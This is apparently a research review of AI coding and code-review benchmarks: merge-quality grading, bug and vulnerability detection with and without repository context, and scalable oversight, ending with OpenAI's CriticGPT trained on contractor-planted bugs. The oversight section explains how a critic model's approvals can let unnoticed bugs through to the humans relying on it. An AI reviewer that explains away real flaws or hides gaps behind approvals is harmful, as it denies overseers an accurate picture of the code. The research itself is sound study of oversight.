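For FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and listed what they would demand before merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*). The checks go well beyond the usual tests:

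- Limits on which files the patch may touch and how much it may change catch edits outside the task's scope.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, since a test that passes on broken code doesn't test the fix.
- If a correct solution uses different names from the developers' version, a language model adapts the tests to it. This is meant to avoid the `get_annotation` problem.
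- A language model judges readability and fit with the project's conventions.

The maintainers mark some requirements as blockers. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted share of the points. At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that sends warnings to the program's error output, and asks that every warning use it. When a warning was several lines long, Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current behaviour could catch the mistake. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of the warning will go there. The maintainer considered this serious enough to block the change.

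Whether it deserves a zero is debatable. The instructions arguably cover it, since they require the function in every warning, but a different maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed the line later. METR's baseline suggests such disagreements are common.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score on FrontierCode 2.0, at 49.1%. That score doesn't measure how much the tests miss, because Cognition's tasks differ from those in SWE-bench and the score combines passing with partial credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page isn't an independent check of that earlier version, because its results come from Cognition.

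Senior SWE-Bench allows a cleaner comparison because it scores the same patches on both tests and quality. The "basic" rate counts patches that pass the behavioural tests. The "tasteful" rate counts those that are also good code, free of bloat and consistent with the project's practices. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge quality, and the benchmark averages their scores.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a basic rate of 62.1% but a tasteful rate of only 34.7%, level with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). Of the 59 tasks Opus 5 passed when judged by tests alone, 26 (44%) failed on quality. That share is close to what METR's maintainers found with older models and different tasks.

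A large gain on the tests also came with a much smaller gain in the tasteful rate. Opus 5 scored about 18 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the basic rate, but only four points higher on the tasteful rate. With 95 tasks, the four-point gain could be due to chance.

Neither company's announcement gives a score for human developers, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall is particular to AI. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only two thirds of the patches that their own projects had merged, so a grader with similar standards would score human developers well below 100%.

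## Do AI reviewers miss problems that lie outside the changed lines?

AI reviewers are more likely to miss problems that lie outside the changed lines. In a large test from October 2026, agents were significantly less likely to catch a bug if the diff alone didn't reveal it, although the best agent still caught at least 48% of such bugs. Some earlier studies found that models reviewed no better, or worse, when they received extra code from the repository. But those models mostly saw a few short extracts that a program had picked for them, rather than searching the repository themselves.

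### How reviews are scored

A test of code review needs a list of known problems in each pull request. A judge, usually another language model, checks which of the reviewer's comments describe a problem on the list. Recall is the share of known problems that the reviewer found, and precision is the share of its comments that match a known problem.

Suppose a pull request has five known problems, and a model writes eight comments, three of which each match a different one of them. Its recall is 3/5, or 60%, and its precision is 3/8, or 37.5%. Many studies combine precision P and recall R into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 46% here.

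If two of the other five comments describe real problems missing from the key, adding them raises precision to 5/8 and recall to 5/7. If the code also contains five problems that neither the humans nor the model noticed, the true recall is only 5/12. An incomplete key makes precision look too low, and can make recall look too low or too high.

Many benchmarks build their answer key from the comments that human reviewers wrote at the time, which leave out many problems. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 80 engineers checked comments that six models had written on 200 pull requests. They confirmed 1,114 problems in addition to the 391 from the original reviews, so the human reviewers had raised only about a quarter of the problems on the final list.

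Experts miss issues even when they try to write a complete answer key. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a key of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Each time experts reviewed the pull requests again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed. In 41 cases, at least three review tools raised the same concern, but it wasn't in the key.

CodeReviewBench's main test therefore uses over 500,000 pull requests to check whether developers changed their code in response to a comment. This test is also biased, because developers ignore some correct comments they consider unimportant. The two methods ranked 11 tools similarly by precision (rank correlation 0.69), but their F1 rankings were unrelated (−0.05), so the top-ranked tool can depend on the method used. Most of the team works for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two members work for companies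 whose tools are ranked.

The choice of judge seems to matter less, at least for overall scores. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), two judge models disagreed on about 3% of the reports. The disagreements went both ways almost equally often, so they nearly cancelled out.

### SWE-PRBench: lower scores with added context

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether more context improves reviews. The benchmark has 350 pull requests from 65 open-source repositories and uses human reviewers' comments as its answer key. It sorts the pull requests into three types by where the evidence for a problem lies. The examples here come from the library program.

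| Type | Where the evidence lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | In the changed lines | The new `days_late` returns zero for late books too |
| Contextual | In unchanged code in the same file | Another function in `dates.py` still expects negative numbers |
| Latent | In a file that depends on the changed one | `reminders.py` still expects negative numbers |

Eight models reviewed a sample of 100 pull requests (40 direct, 40 contextual and 20 latent) in three settings. The first contained the diff and a short summary of it, the second added code from around the changes, and the third added outlines of the tests. The table shows the share of human-flagged issues that each model found in the first setting, and its overall score in all three.

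| Model | Issues found, diff only | Score, diff only | Score, with surrounding code | Score, with tests too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
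| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

The paper's summary gives the share of issues found as 15–31%, but the lowest figure in its results is 21%. All eight models scored lower with the most context than with the diff alone. Kumar describes the decline as steady, although both Mistral models improved slightly between the second and third settings.

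Scores dropped most on contextual problems, which the surrounding code should have made easier. Sonnet's score on them fell from 0.22 to 0.10, and DeepSeek's from 0.20 to 0.10. Kumar concludes that models lose track of the changed lines when those lines appear among unchanged ones, and recommends giving reviewers only the diff.

The experiment can't support such a general recommendation. Even the setting with the most context contained only about 2,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 for the diff alone. The models couldn't open another file or search for the callers of a function. They didn't always see the whole diff either, because the prompt included at most four changed files and the median pull request changes six.

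The extra code may have displaced some of the diff, which could explain part of the decline. The second setting was only about 200 tokens longer than the first, yet the paper's specification allots 400 to 800 tokens to code from the changed files.

The overall score also doesn't show what got worse, because it combines issues found and precision with penalties for false claims and repetition. Kumar reports the share of issues found only for the first setting. With more context, the models may have found fewer problems or made more false claims, which would call for different remedies.

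The three types are less reliable than they look. Kumar assigned them by checking whether reviewers had attached their comments to changed lines. A reviewer who noticed the broken reminders would probably comment on the changed line in `dates.py`, so the problem could count as direct even though the evidence is in another file. The paper also gives two different breakdowns of its 350 pull requests. One is 34% direct, 40% contextual and 26% latent, and the other is 66% direct, 21% contextual and 12% latent.

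Kumar is the study's only author and checked the judge against the scoring rules on just 30 comments. The data is public, so other researchers could repeat the test with longer prompts. The current results show that these models did worse on a short prompt with a few hundred tokens of extra code, but not that access to a whole repository harms review.

### AACR-Bench: results by level of context

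AACR-Bench covers ten programming languages, whereas earlier full-repository benchmarks, such as CodeFuse-CR-Bench, covered only Python. The engineers also labelled how much context a reviewer would need to notice each problem. They judged that 754 problems needed only the changed lines, 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 needed the wider repository.

Five models reviewed the pull requests, first with no extra code, then with three extracts from the repository. A program chose the extracts by keyword or by meaning. The table shows the models' recall.

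| Model | Changed lines | Rest of file | Repository | Repository, keyword search | Repository, search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8% | 40.5% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 32.4% | 36.9% | 34.3% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 33.8% | 22.6% | 17.6% | 19.3% | 18.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.4% | 24.9% | 21.0% | 19.3% | 17.6% |

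The first three columns of scores come from models that received no extra code. All five models found a smaller share of the problems that needed the repository than of those visible in the changed lines, with gaps from 2 points for DeepSeek to 16 for Qwen. Adding the extracts made almost no difference to average recall on repository problems, which was 31% without them and 30% with either kind of search.

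GPT-5.2 found 43% of the repository problems without seeing the repository, partly because this group includes problems that depend on the pull request's title and description, which every model received. Another reason is that all five models had helped write the answer key, so each was partly tested on problems it had found before. These scores are therefore probably too high, and the measured gap between local and repository problems may be too small.

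Zhang and colleagues also report that keyword search reduced Claude's F1 score by 31%, but this drop appears to come from mislabelled rows. The overall recall figures for keyword search match the breakdown by level exactly if each row is assigned to a different model from the one named. With the rows corrected, Claude's F1 score is almost the same with keyword search (14.6%) as without it (14.5%).

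The models also worked as agents in Claude Code, where they could search the repository themselves. As an agent, Sonnet 4.5 wrote far fewer comments. Its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. The authors suggest that agents become so focused on their searches that they overlook obvious problems.

The difference between the prompts is a simpler explanation. The agent's prompt told it to skip general code quality concerns and anything that required interpretation, while the ordinary prompt asked for comments on maintainability. Maintainability and readability problems make up 42% of the answer key.

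The paper also reports that agents, unlike the other methods, did better when a problem needed more context. DeepSeek's recall as an agent was 8.0% on repository problems and 4.3% on problems in the changed lines. But 8.0% is only about 19 problems, and the agent figures are inconsistent. Sonnet's recall is between 12% and 17% at every context level, so its overall recall can't be the 10.1% that the paper reports.

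### Agents that can search the repository

CRBugBench is a stronger test of agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built it from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source repositories in five languages. Human reviewers caught about half of the bugs before the merge. The rest were reported later, and the team traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it.

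Each agent got a working copy of the repository from before the merge, with all later history removed. It could read any file and run code, and nobody told it that the change contained a bug. It then listed its findings in order of severity. It succeeded if a majority of three judge models agreed that any of its first five findings described the known bug.

| Model, in GitHub's Copilot CLI | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs discovered after merging |
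|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

The columns group the bugs by when people noticed them, and the percentages are the agents' recall. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the last column, so a recall of 64.2% is impressive. However, the study didn't measure precision. Opus 5 reported roughly six findings per review, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't match a known bug were right.

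The diff alone was enough to reveal 46% of the bugs. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files, or running the code. After adjusting for the size of the change, the model and other factors, the odds of catching a bug visible in the diff were 2.6 times the odds of catching a hidden one. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of catching a hidden bug would have about a 72% chance of catching a similar visible one.

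Opus 5 caught 71.9% of all the bugs, so it must have caught at least 48% of the hidden ones, even if it caught every visible one. The study doesn't report a separate result for cross-file bugs, so we can't tell whether they are harder to catch than bugs that require running the code.

The agents' scores fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 bugs from two private repositories at a large company. Only 23% of these bugs were visible in the diff, a smaller share than for the public bugs, but that explains just a fifth of the drop. The private repositories are also larger, averaging over 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. And the models can't have trained on the private repositories, whereas they may have trained on fixes for some of the public bugs.

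Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in only 56.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail at diagnosis rather than at finding the right code. That is probably true for bugs visible in the diff. The figures don't show whether it is also true for bugs that aren't visible there, because the file containing the bug is usually one that the pull request changed. An agent could open the faulty file, `dates.py`, without opening `reminders.py`, which contains the evidence of the bug.

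### When context helps and when it misleads

The clearest benefit from context comes from a study of short changes to Go code. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a model reviewed 1,438 changes. A review succeeded if at least one of its comments led a separate editing model to make exactly the same revision as the human developers. Even the human reviewers' comments met this standard only 36.1% of the time.

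The model succeeded on 21.8% of the changes without extra context, and on 25.6% when it also saw the whole function around the change and similar code from other files in the same pull request. In one case, a new function for deleting test data called an old version of an interface, while the matching function for creating the data, in another file, used the newer version. The mismatch wasn't visible in the diff, but the model noticed it when it could also see the other file.

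Adding the definitions and uses of every name in the changed lines brought no further gain. Combining the comments written with and without context raised the success rate to 28.0%, so the added code may have distracted the model from some problems. But the combined list was also longer, and a second attempt with the same context might also have found something new. Asking for a list of issues instead of the most important one had raised the rate from 17.2% to 21.8%, a slightly larger gain than the context brought.

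Context can also mislead an agent that relies on it too much. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, a condition did not serve the purpose given in both a code comment and the pull request's description, but every model accepted it. In another, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

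Running the code is one way to test such claims, but the agents did so in only 8% of their steps. Opus 5 ran code slightly more often than average, and this sometimes helped. In one task, it installed the build tools and proved that a required file was missing from the finished program.

These results suggest that context helps when it contains information needed to review the change, such as which functions call `days_late` and what they do with a negative result. Code chosen because it looks similar may lack this information, and it can distract the model or crowd out the change itself. An agent can look up what it needs, but it also has to check whether the comments and code it finds are right.

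### Missing bugs in plain view

Models also miss bugs that are visible in the diff, so more context can't fix everything. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced SWE-bench bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and used a model to filter out those that needed outside context. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found only about a third of the 174 bugs. However, the filter looked at the later fix rather than the original change, so some of these bugs may still have needed outside context.

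In the same test, the judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

Long changes are also harder for AI reviewers. In CodeReviewBench, the tools' average F1 score was nearly 28 points lower for pull requests of at least 1,000 lines than for those of at most 50, almost entirely because of lower recall. Longer changes probably contain more problems, so a tool that writes only a few comments would find a smaller share of them even if it read every line carefully. In CRBugBench, where each task has one known bug, agents were also less likely to find it in a larger change.

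When agents search for bugs without a diff, they tend to find local ones. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents audit 20 repositories, then compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through each repository a few files at a time and found 20.8% of those bugs. Two other models, each asked to audit a whole repository in one session, found less than 1%.

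Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing entries in lookup tables made up 0.7% of the findings and 5.1% of the fixes. A wrong calculation is often visible where it occurs, but a reader can spot a missing entry only by knowing from elsewhere that it should exist. The difference may also partly reflect how bugs are found, since users run the program and report what fails, while the agents mostly read the code.

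The maintainers' fixes also don't cover every bug. A panel of models judged that 84% of the findings that matched no fix were real bugs. The agents had low recall because they found different bugs from the maintainers, not because most of their findings were wrong.

### Does skill at writing code predict skill at reviewing it?

Newer models have become better at both reviewing and writing code. From February to July 2026, the best score on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, and scores for writing code also rose quickly.

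Among models of similar strength, code-writing scores are a poor guide to reviewing ability. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro but lost on DeepSWE. On CRBugBench, Opus 4.8 was better at finding bugs that human reviewers had caught, while GPT-5.5 was slightly better at finding bugs they had missed. In CR-Bench-v2, the small GPT-5 mini found as many known bugs as GPT-5.2 when both could revise their reviews, but fewer of its comments were useful.

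The software around the model can also hide differences in skill between models. CodeReviewBench ran three combinations of models in one fixed review harness, and each found 48 of the 136 listed issues, though not the same 48. In a simpler tool that reviewed each change in a single pass, recall varied by 15 points across four model families.

None of these studies tested the same models on matched writing and reviewing tasks. The closest evidence comes from *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), which found that extra training on SWE-bench tasks didn't consistently improve other kinds of coding, even in the same repository. Its tests covered editing, generating and completing code but not review, so the results only suggest that training on bug fixes may not make a model a better reviewer.

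## Can a security flaw be judged from one function?

A security flaw often can't be judged from one function, because the function's safety may depend on what its callers do, which its own code doesn't show. Models that can look up the callers sometimes do much better at telling flawed functions from safe ones, but in other tests the extra code helps little or not at all. Models also miss flaws even when they have all the code they need.

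Suppose a C function, `copy_name`, copies a user's name into a space with room for 50 characters without checking the name's length. If every function that calls `copy_name` has already rejected longer names, the program is safe. If one caller skips the check, a long name overwrites whatever is next to that space in memory, and the program has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. The code of `copy_name` is identical in both cases, so we can't tell whether it is vulnerable without knowing its callers. A reviewer might still recommend adding a check to `copy_name` as a precaution, without concluding that the program is vulnerable.

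### What "vulnerable" meant in the older datasets

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, published in leading venues from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function contained a flaw.

Risse and colleagues then examined three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. These generally label a function as vulnerable if developers changed it while fixing a security flaw. Two security researchers independently checked 100 such functions from each dataset, reading the fix and any public report of the flaw. They concluded that only 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were the source of a vulnerability. Developers had changed many of the others only to match the fix, for example by passing an extra argument to the repaired function.

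That left 151 real vulnerabilities, and the researchers judged that none of them could be confirmed from the function alone. Most depended on what another function does or on which arguments the callers pass. For example, one function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if that argument is zero, but the function's code doesn't show whether any caller can pass zero.

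The same problem affects functions labelled as secure. The researchers took 90 of these and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each one would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

This standard is strict because the function alone must settle the question, and useful clues aren't enough. An unchecked copy is good reason for suspicion, and a model that flags it may often be right. The study shows that the code alone doesn't determine the labels, but it doesn't show that function-level warnings are worthless.

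It also shows how a model could score well without understanding the code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring word order. The table compares the classifier's F1 scores with the best published ones.

| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published method |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 11% | 48% |

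On the BigVul and Devign datasets, using word counts alone worked almost as well as the best methods. This doesn't prove that the best methods relied on the same superficial cues, and DiverseVul seems to contain fewer of them.

PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset, fixed many of the problems with labels and duplicates. According to *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), it merges four older datasets but leaves out Devign, because many of Devign's changes had nothing to do with security. It also removes functions that were identical apart from formatting, so a model can't succeed by recognising a copy from its training data. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions, according to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026). Part of the dataset pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version, which is a good test because superficial cues are nearly the same in both.

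PrimeVul keeps only fixes that changed a single function, to make its labels reliable. This filter doesn't supply missing information about callers, and it probably excludes many flaws that involve several functions. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives examples of fixes that look trivial, although nobody could tell from the function alone that it needed fixing.

### The same functions with and without their callers

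*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used 879 of PrimeVul's flaws to measure how much the surrounding code helps. The benchmark, JitVul, supplies each function before and after the fix, together with the repository. A model gets a pair right only if it calls the first version vulnerable and the second safe. The table shows the share of pairs that GPT-4o got right.

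| What GPT-4o could see | Basic prompt | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| The function alone | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| The function and up to five related callers and callees | 1.0% | 18.7% |
| The function, with tools to look up callers and callees | 17.6% | 19.1% |

A function's callees are the functions it calls. With the basic prompt, letting the model look things up seemed to help a lot. Telling it to reason step by step helped almost as much without showing it any new code, and with that prompt the lookup tools added only four points.

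All of these scores are poor. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right. GPT-4o did worse than that because it often gave both versions the same answer, usually "vulnerable". Some of the improvement may come from more varied answers rather than more accurate ones, since pairs with both labels wrong also tended to become more common as scores rose.

This weakness does not show in F1 scores. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's F1 score was 66% when it was given only the function and 58% when it also had the tools, so the better method looks worse. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 67%.

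Newer methods also did worse on JitVul than on PrimeVul, as *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, April 2026) seems at first to suggest that models don't need a function's callers to judge whether it is vulnerable. The study gave four smaller models functions from 509 known vulnerabilities, with and without related code. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified about 98% of the functions as vulnerable in either case. GPT-4.1 Mini classified 74% as vulnerable when given the function alone, but only 54% when the callees were included. In a sample of answers based on the function alone, Haiku correctly explained the flaw 94% of the time.

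However, every function in this test was vulnerable, so always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. Haiku's explanations show that it can often point to the dangerous code, but not that it would accept the same code in a program whose callers make it safe.

### Flaws that break a project's own rules

In *Antaeus*, Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent comparison, using 35 C and C++ repositories, each with a known flaw in access control or in what information the program reveals. In libvirt, which manages virtual machines, one function changes a setting without first rejecting callers that have read-only access. Every line looks correct, and the missing check is noticeable only because similar functions in the project have it.

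The Antaeus system first ranks functions by their relevance to security, which cuts the number to examine by about 97%. The system then gives the model each remaining function, the code of the functions it calls, and a summary of the whole project, including who may use the project and what it has to protect. The model lists the sensitive operations and the conditions that make each one safe. If the model reports the same missing condition for many similar operations in the project, the system treats the omission as normal for that project and drops the warning.

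| Setup, with Claude Opus 4.7 | Known flaws found, out of 35 | Other warnings per run |
|---|---|---|
| Each function alone | 9 | 2,009 |
| Antaeus | 20 | 1,732 |
| Agent exploring freely | 5 | 410 |
| Agent given the ranked functions | 13 | 1,060 |

Antaeus found more than twice as many flaws as the same model reading each function alone, and raised fewer other warnings. Antaeus found 11 flaws instead of 20 when the team removed only the project summary, and 13 when they removed only the nearby code. The libvirt flaw was among those it missed without the summary. Context therefore explains much of the improvement, though the same team designed the system and ran the comparison.

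The free agent could have read everything Antaeus supplied, but it examined only some of the functions. As with Claude Code on PolyCodeEval, access to a repository didn't ensure that the agent found what it needed.

Armillotta and colleagues counted every warning that didn't match the known flaw as false, although some may describe real flaws that nobody has reported. But they also counted a flaw as found if it turned up in any of three runs, while the warning counts are averages for one run. If the other warnings are mostly wrong, a single run therefore finds fewer real flaws than the table suggests.

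### How well agents search real codebases

False-alarm rates look very different when somebody checks each warning. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness on a TypeScript program in real use, whose flaws were not public at the time. Each model searched about 150 files and then reviewed its own findings. A separate process checked the remaining findings against the source code and, where possible, with a working demonstration. The table shows six of the 24 results, averaged over two runs.

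| Model | Confirmed security flaws per run | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50 | 5.5% |

The last column includes findings that the process couldn't resolve. The rates shown are the highest and lowest of all 24 combinations, so even the noisiest model was correct about two thirds of the time.

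The study can't show what share of all the flaws the models found, because nobody knows how many there are. Together the models found 265, of which GLM-5.3 found 160 over its two runs. Of the 265, 38 were each found by only one model, so a search with a single model would probably miss many flaws.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested whether agents benefit from a call graph, a map of which functions call which. Compared with a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt plus the map raised the number of confirmed flaws for three cheaper models. GPT-5.5 found 80 with both setups, but its false reports fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the detailed prompt, because adding the map to it helped only the smallest model find more flaws, and the other three found fewer. The agents could probably trace many of the calls without the map. Results also varied a lot between runs.

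*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of whether agents can trace a flaw through a program. Agents receive a repository and the title and description of a known flaw, and must find both the entry point, where outside input arrives, and the critical operation, where the flaw takes effect. Of the 31 flaws with the longest paths between these two points, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, located seven (23%).

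The scoring was strict, since both locations had to be within five lines of the reference. In about 30% of the failures, the agent found at least one correct file but no correct line. When an agent got only one location right, it was the critical operation in 80 cases and the entry point in 32. Agents were better at spotting the dangerous code than at working out how input reaches it, which a single function usually doesn't show. The study tested only open-weight models on these flaws, so the leading closed models may do better.

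Large searches also produce more candidate vulnerabilities than people can quickly handle. Project Glasswing, an AI-driven search for vulnerabilities, had 23,019 candidates by 22 May 2026, according to figures that Armillotta and colleagues cite. It had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers, and 97 had been fixed. These figures don't show how many of the rest were false alarms.

### When the model has all the code

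In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (May 2026), Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues asked 14 models whether C programs of up to 400 lines had properties such as using memory safely or always finishing. Each program was a single file that the models saw in full, so missing callers can't explain their errors. Formal verification tools had established the answer to each of the 500 tasks, and the property failed in half of them.

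Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 98.3% of the cases where the property held. It caught 92.0% of the violations, but only 77.7% of those in programs of 101–200 lines. Qwen3-32B's rate fell much further, from 90.0% on programs of up to 25 lines to 32.1% on those of 101–200 lines.

Length may not be the only cause, since longer programs can also be harder in other ways. The decline was not steady for Opus 4.7. It caught 82.8% of violations in all programs over 100 lines, so it must have done better above 200 lines than just below. These figures are uncertain because programs over 100 lines contain only a few dozen violations.

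The models in this comparison answered without extended reasoning. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length about the same code, its overall score rose enough to imply that it caught about 78% of violations instead of 57%. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

Opus 4.7 also sorted the 1,069 violations that the models missed in one run. In 44% of cases, the model overlooked the input or sequence of events that causes the problem. In 27%, it noticed the problem but explained it away. For example, one program writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure. Devstral 2 worked out both sizes correctly but decided that the extra byte was acceptable because it probably wouldn't cause a crash. The task was to check whether every write stayed within bounds, so the extra byte was a violation. The percentages are approximate because Opus 4.7 was one of the models being tested and people checked only some of the responses.

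Models also dismiss real problems in larger codebases. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, models reviewed their own findings and rejected 1,232 reports. A later check found that 680 of these were correct. Many of them duplicated findings the model had kept, but the models still discarded about one in ten of the distinct problems they had correctly identified, including both ordinary bugs and security flaws.

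These results help explain why AI reviewers of ordinary pull requests miss many bugs that the diff reveals, and more that it doesn't. Some mistakes happen because the reviewer lacks information, which it can get by looking up the function's callers. More context won't correct the mistakes it makes when it already has the information it needs. If a reviewer suspects a real flaw but then dismisses it, its report won't mention the problem, and the people relying on that report won't know to check.

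## How can people and AI check a large codebase that AI wrote?

AI reviewers help people check more code than they could read themselves, but approving every part of a program doesn't establish that the whole is correct. Someone also has to check how the parts work together, by running the assembled program, comparing each change with written rules, or proving a statement about the whole. Proof gives the strongest assurance, provided that the statement accurately describes what the program should do.

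### The oversight argument

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Judging an answer is usually easier than writing it, but a long or difficult answer can look right when it is wrong. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" use AI to help people judge AI's work. A critic model lists possible faults, and a person decides whether each one is real, which is easier than finding the faults unaided.

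A critic's bug reports are easier to check than its approvals. A person can check a reported bug by reading the lines in question or running the code. If the critic reports nothing, the code may be correct or the critic may have missed something. Suppose 30% of changes contain a serious bug, and a critic catches 70% of those bugs and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 changes, it approves the 70 without a serious bug and nine with one, so about 11% of the approved changes contain a serious bug. If a team merges 20 approved changes and the bugs are independent, the chance that none has a serious bug is about 9%.

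Even a perfect critic would not be enough if it saw only one part at a time. In the shop program that showed customers an old price, both functions did what their descriptions required, so a critic could correctly approve each one. To approve the program, a reviewer has to know what each part is supposed to do for the others and check that the parts together produce the behaviour the owner wants.

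### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested the idea on code in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on code written by ChatGPT. Raters often can't tell whether a critique of unfamiliar code is any good, so the team mostly trained it on code with known bugs:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into one of ChatGPT's answers and describes it as if reporting it in a review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
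2. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code. This is easier because the contractor knows what the critiques should have caught.
3. The team trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It then trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
4. When the critic is in use, it has to quote a passage before commenting on it. A search produces 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of r + λh, where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a setting.

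A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each answer, and could run the code. Contractors who didn't know who or what wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own mistakes.

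People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT by itself, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They deleted the model's comments more often than they added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false claims.

The code samples were short, and the critic couldn't open other files. McAleese and colleagues note that a real bug can span many lines and be hard to locate or explain, but they didn't investigate such bugs. The old price in the shop comes from this kind of bug. A critic could quote `set_price` and comment that it should clear the cache, but only if it had the information that another function used a cache.

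Later tests of AI reviewers, such as CRBugBench, use real repositories but measure the AI on its own. They don't show whether people judge a large change better with the AI's report than without it. McAleese and colleagues made that comparison for short code.

### How teams review AI code now

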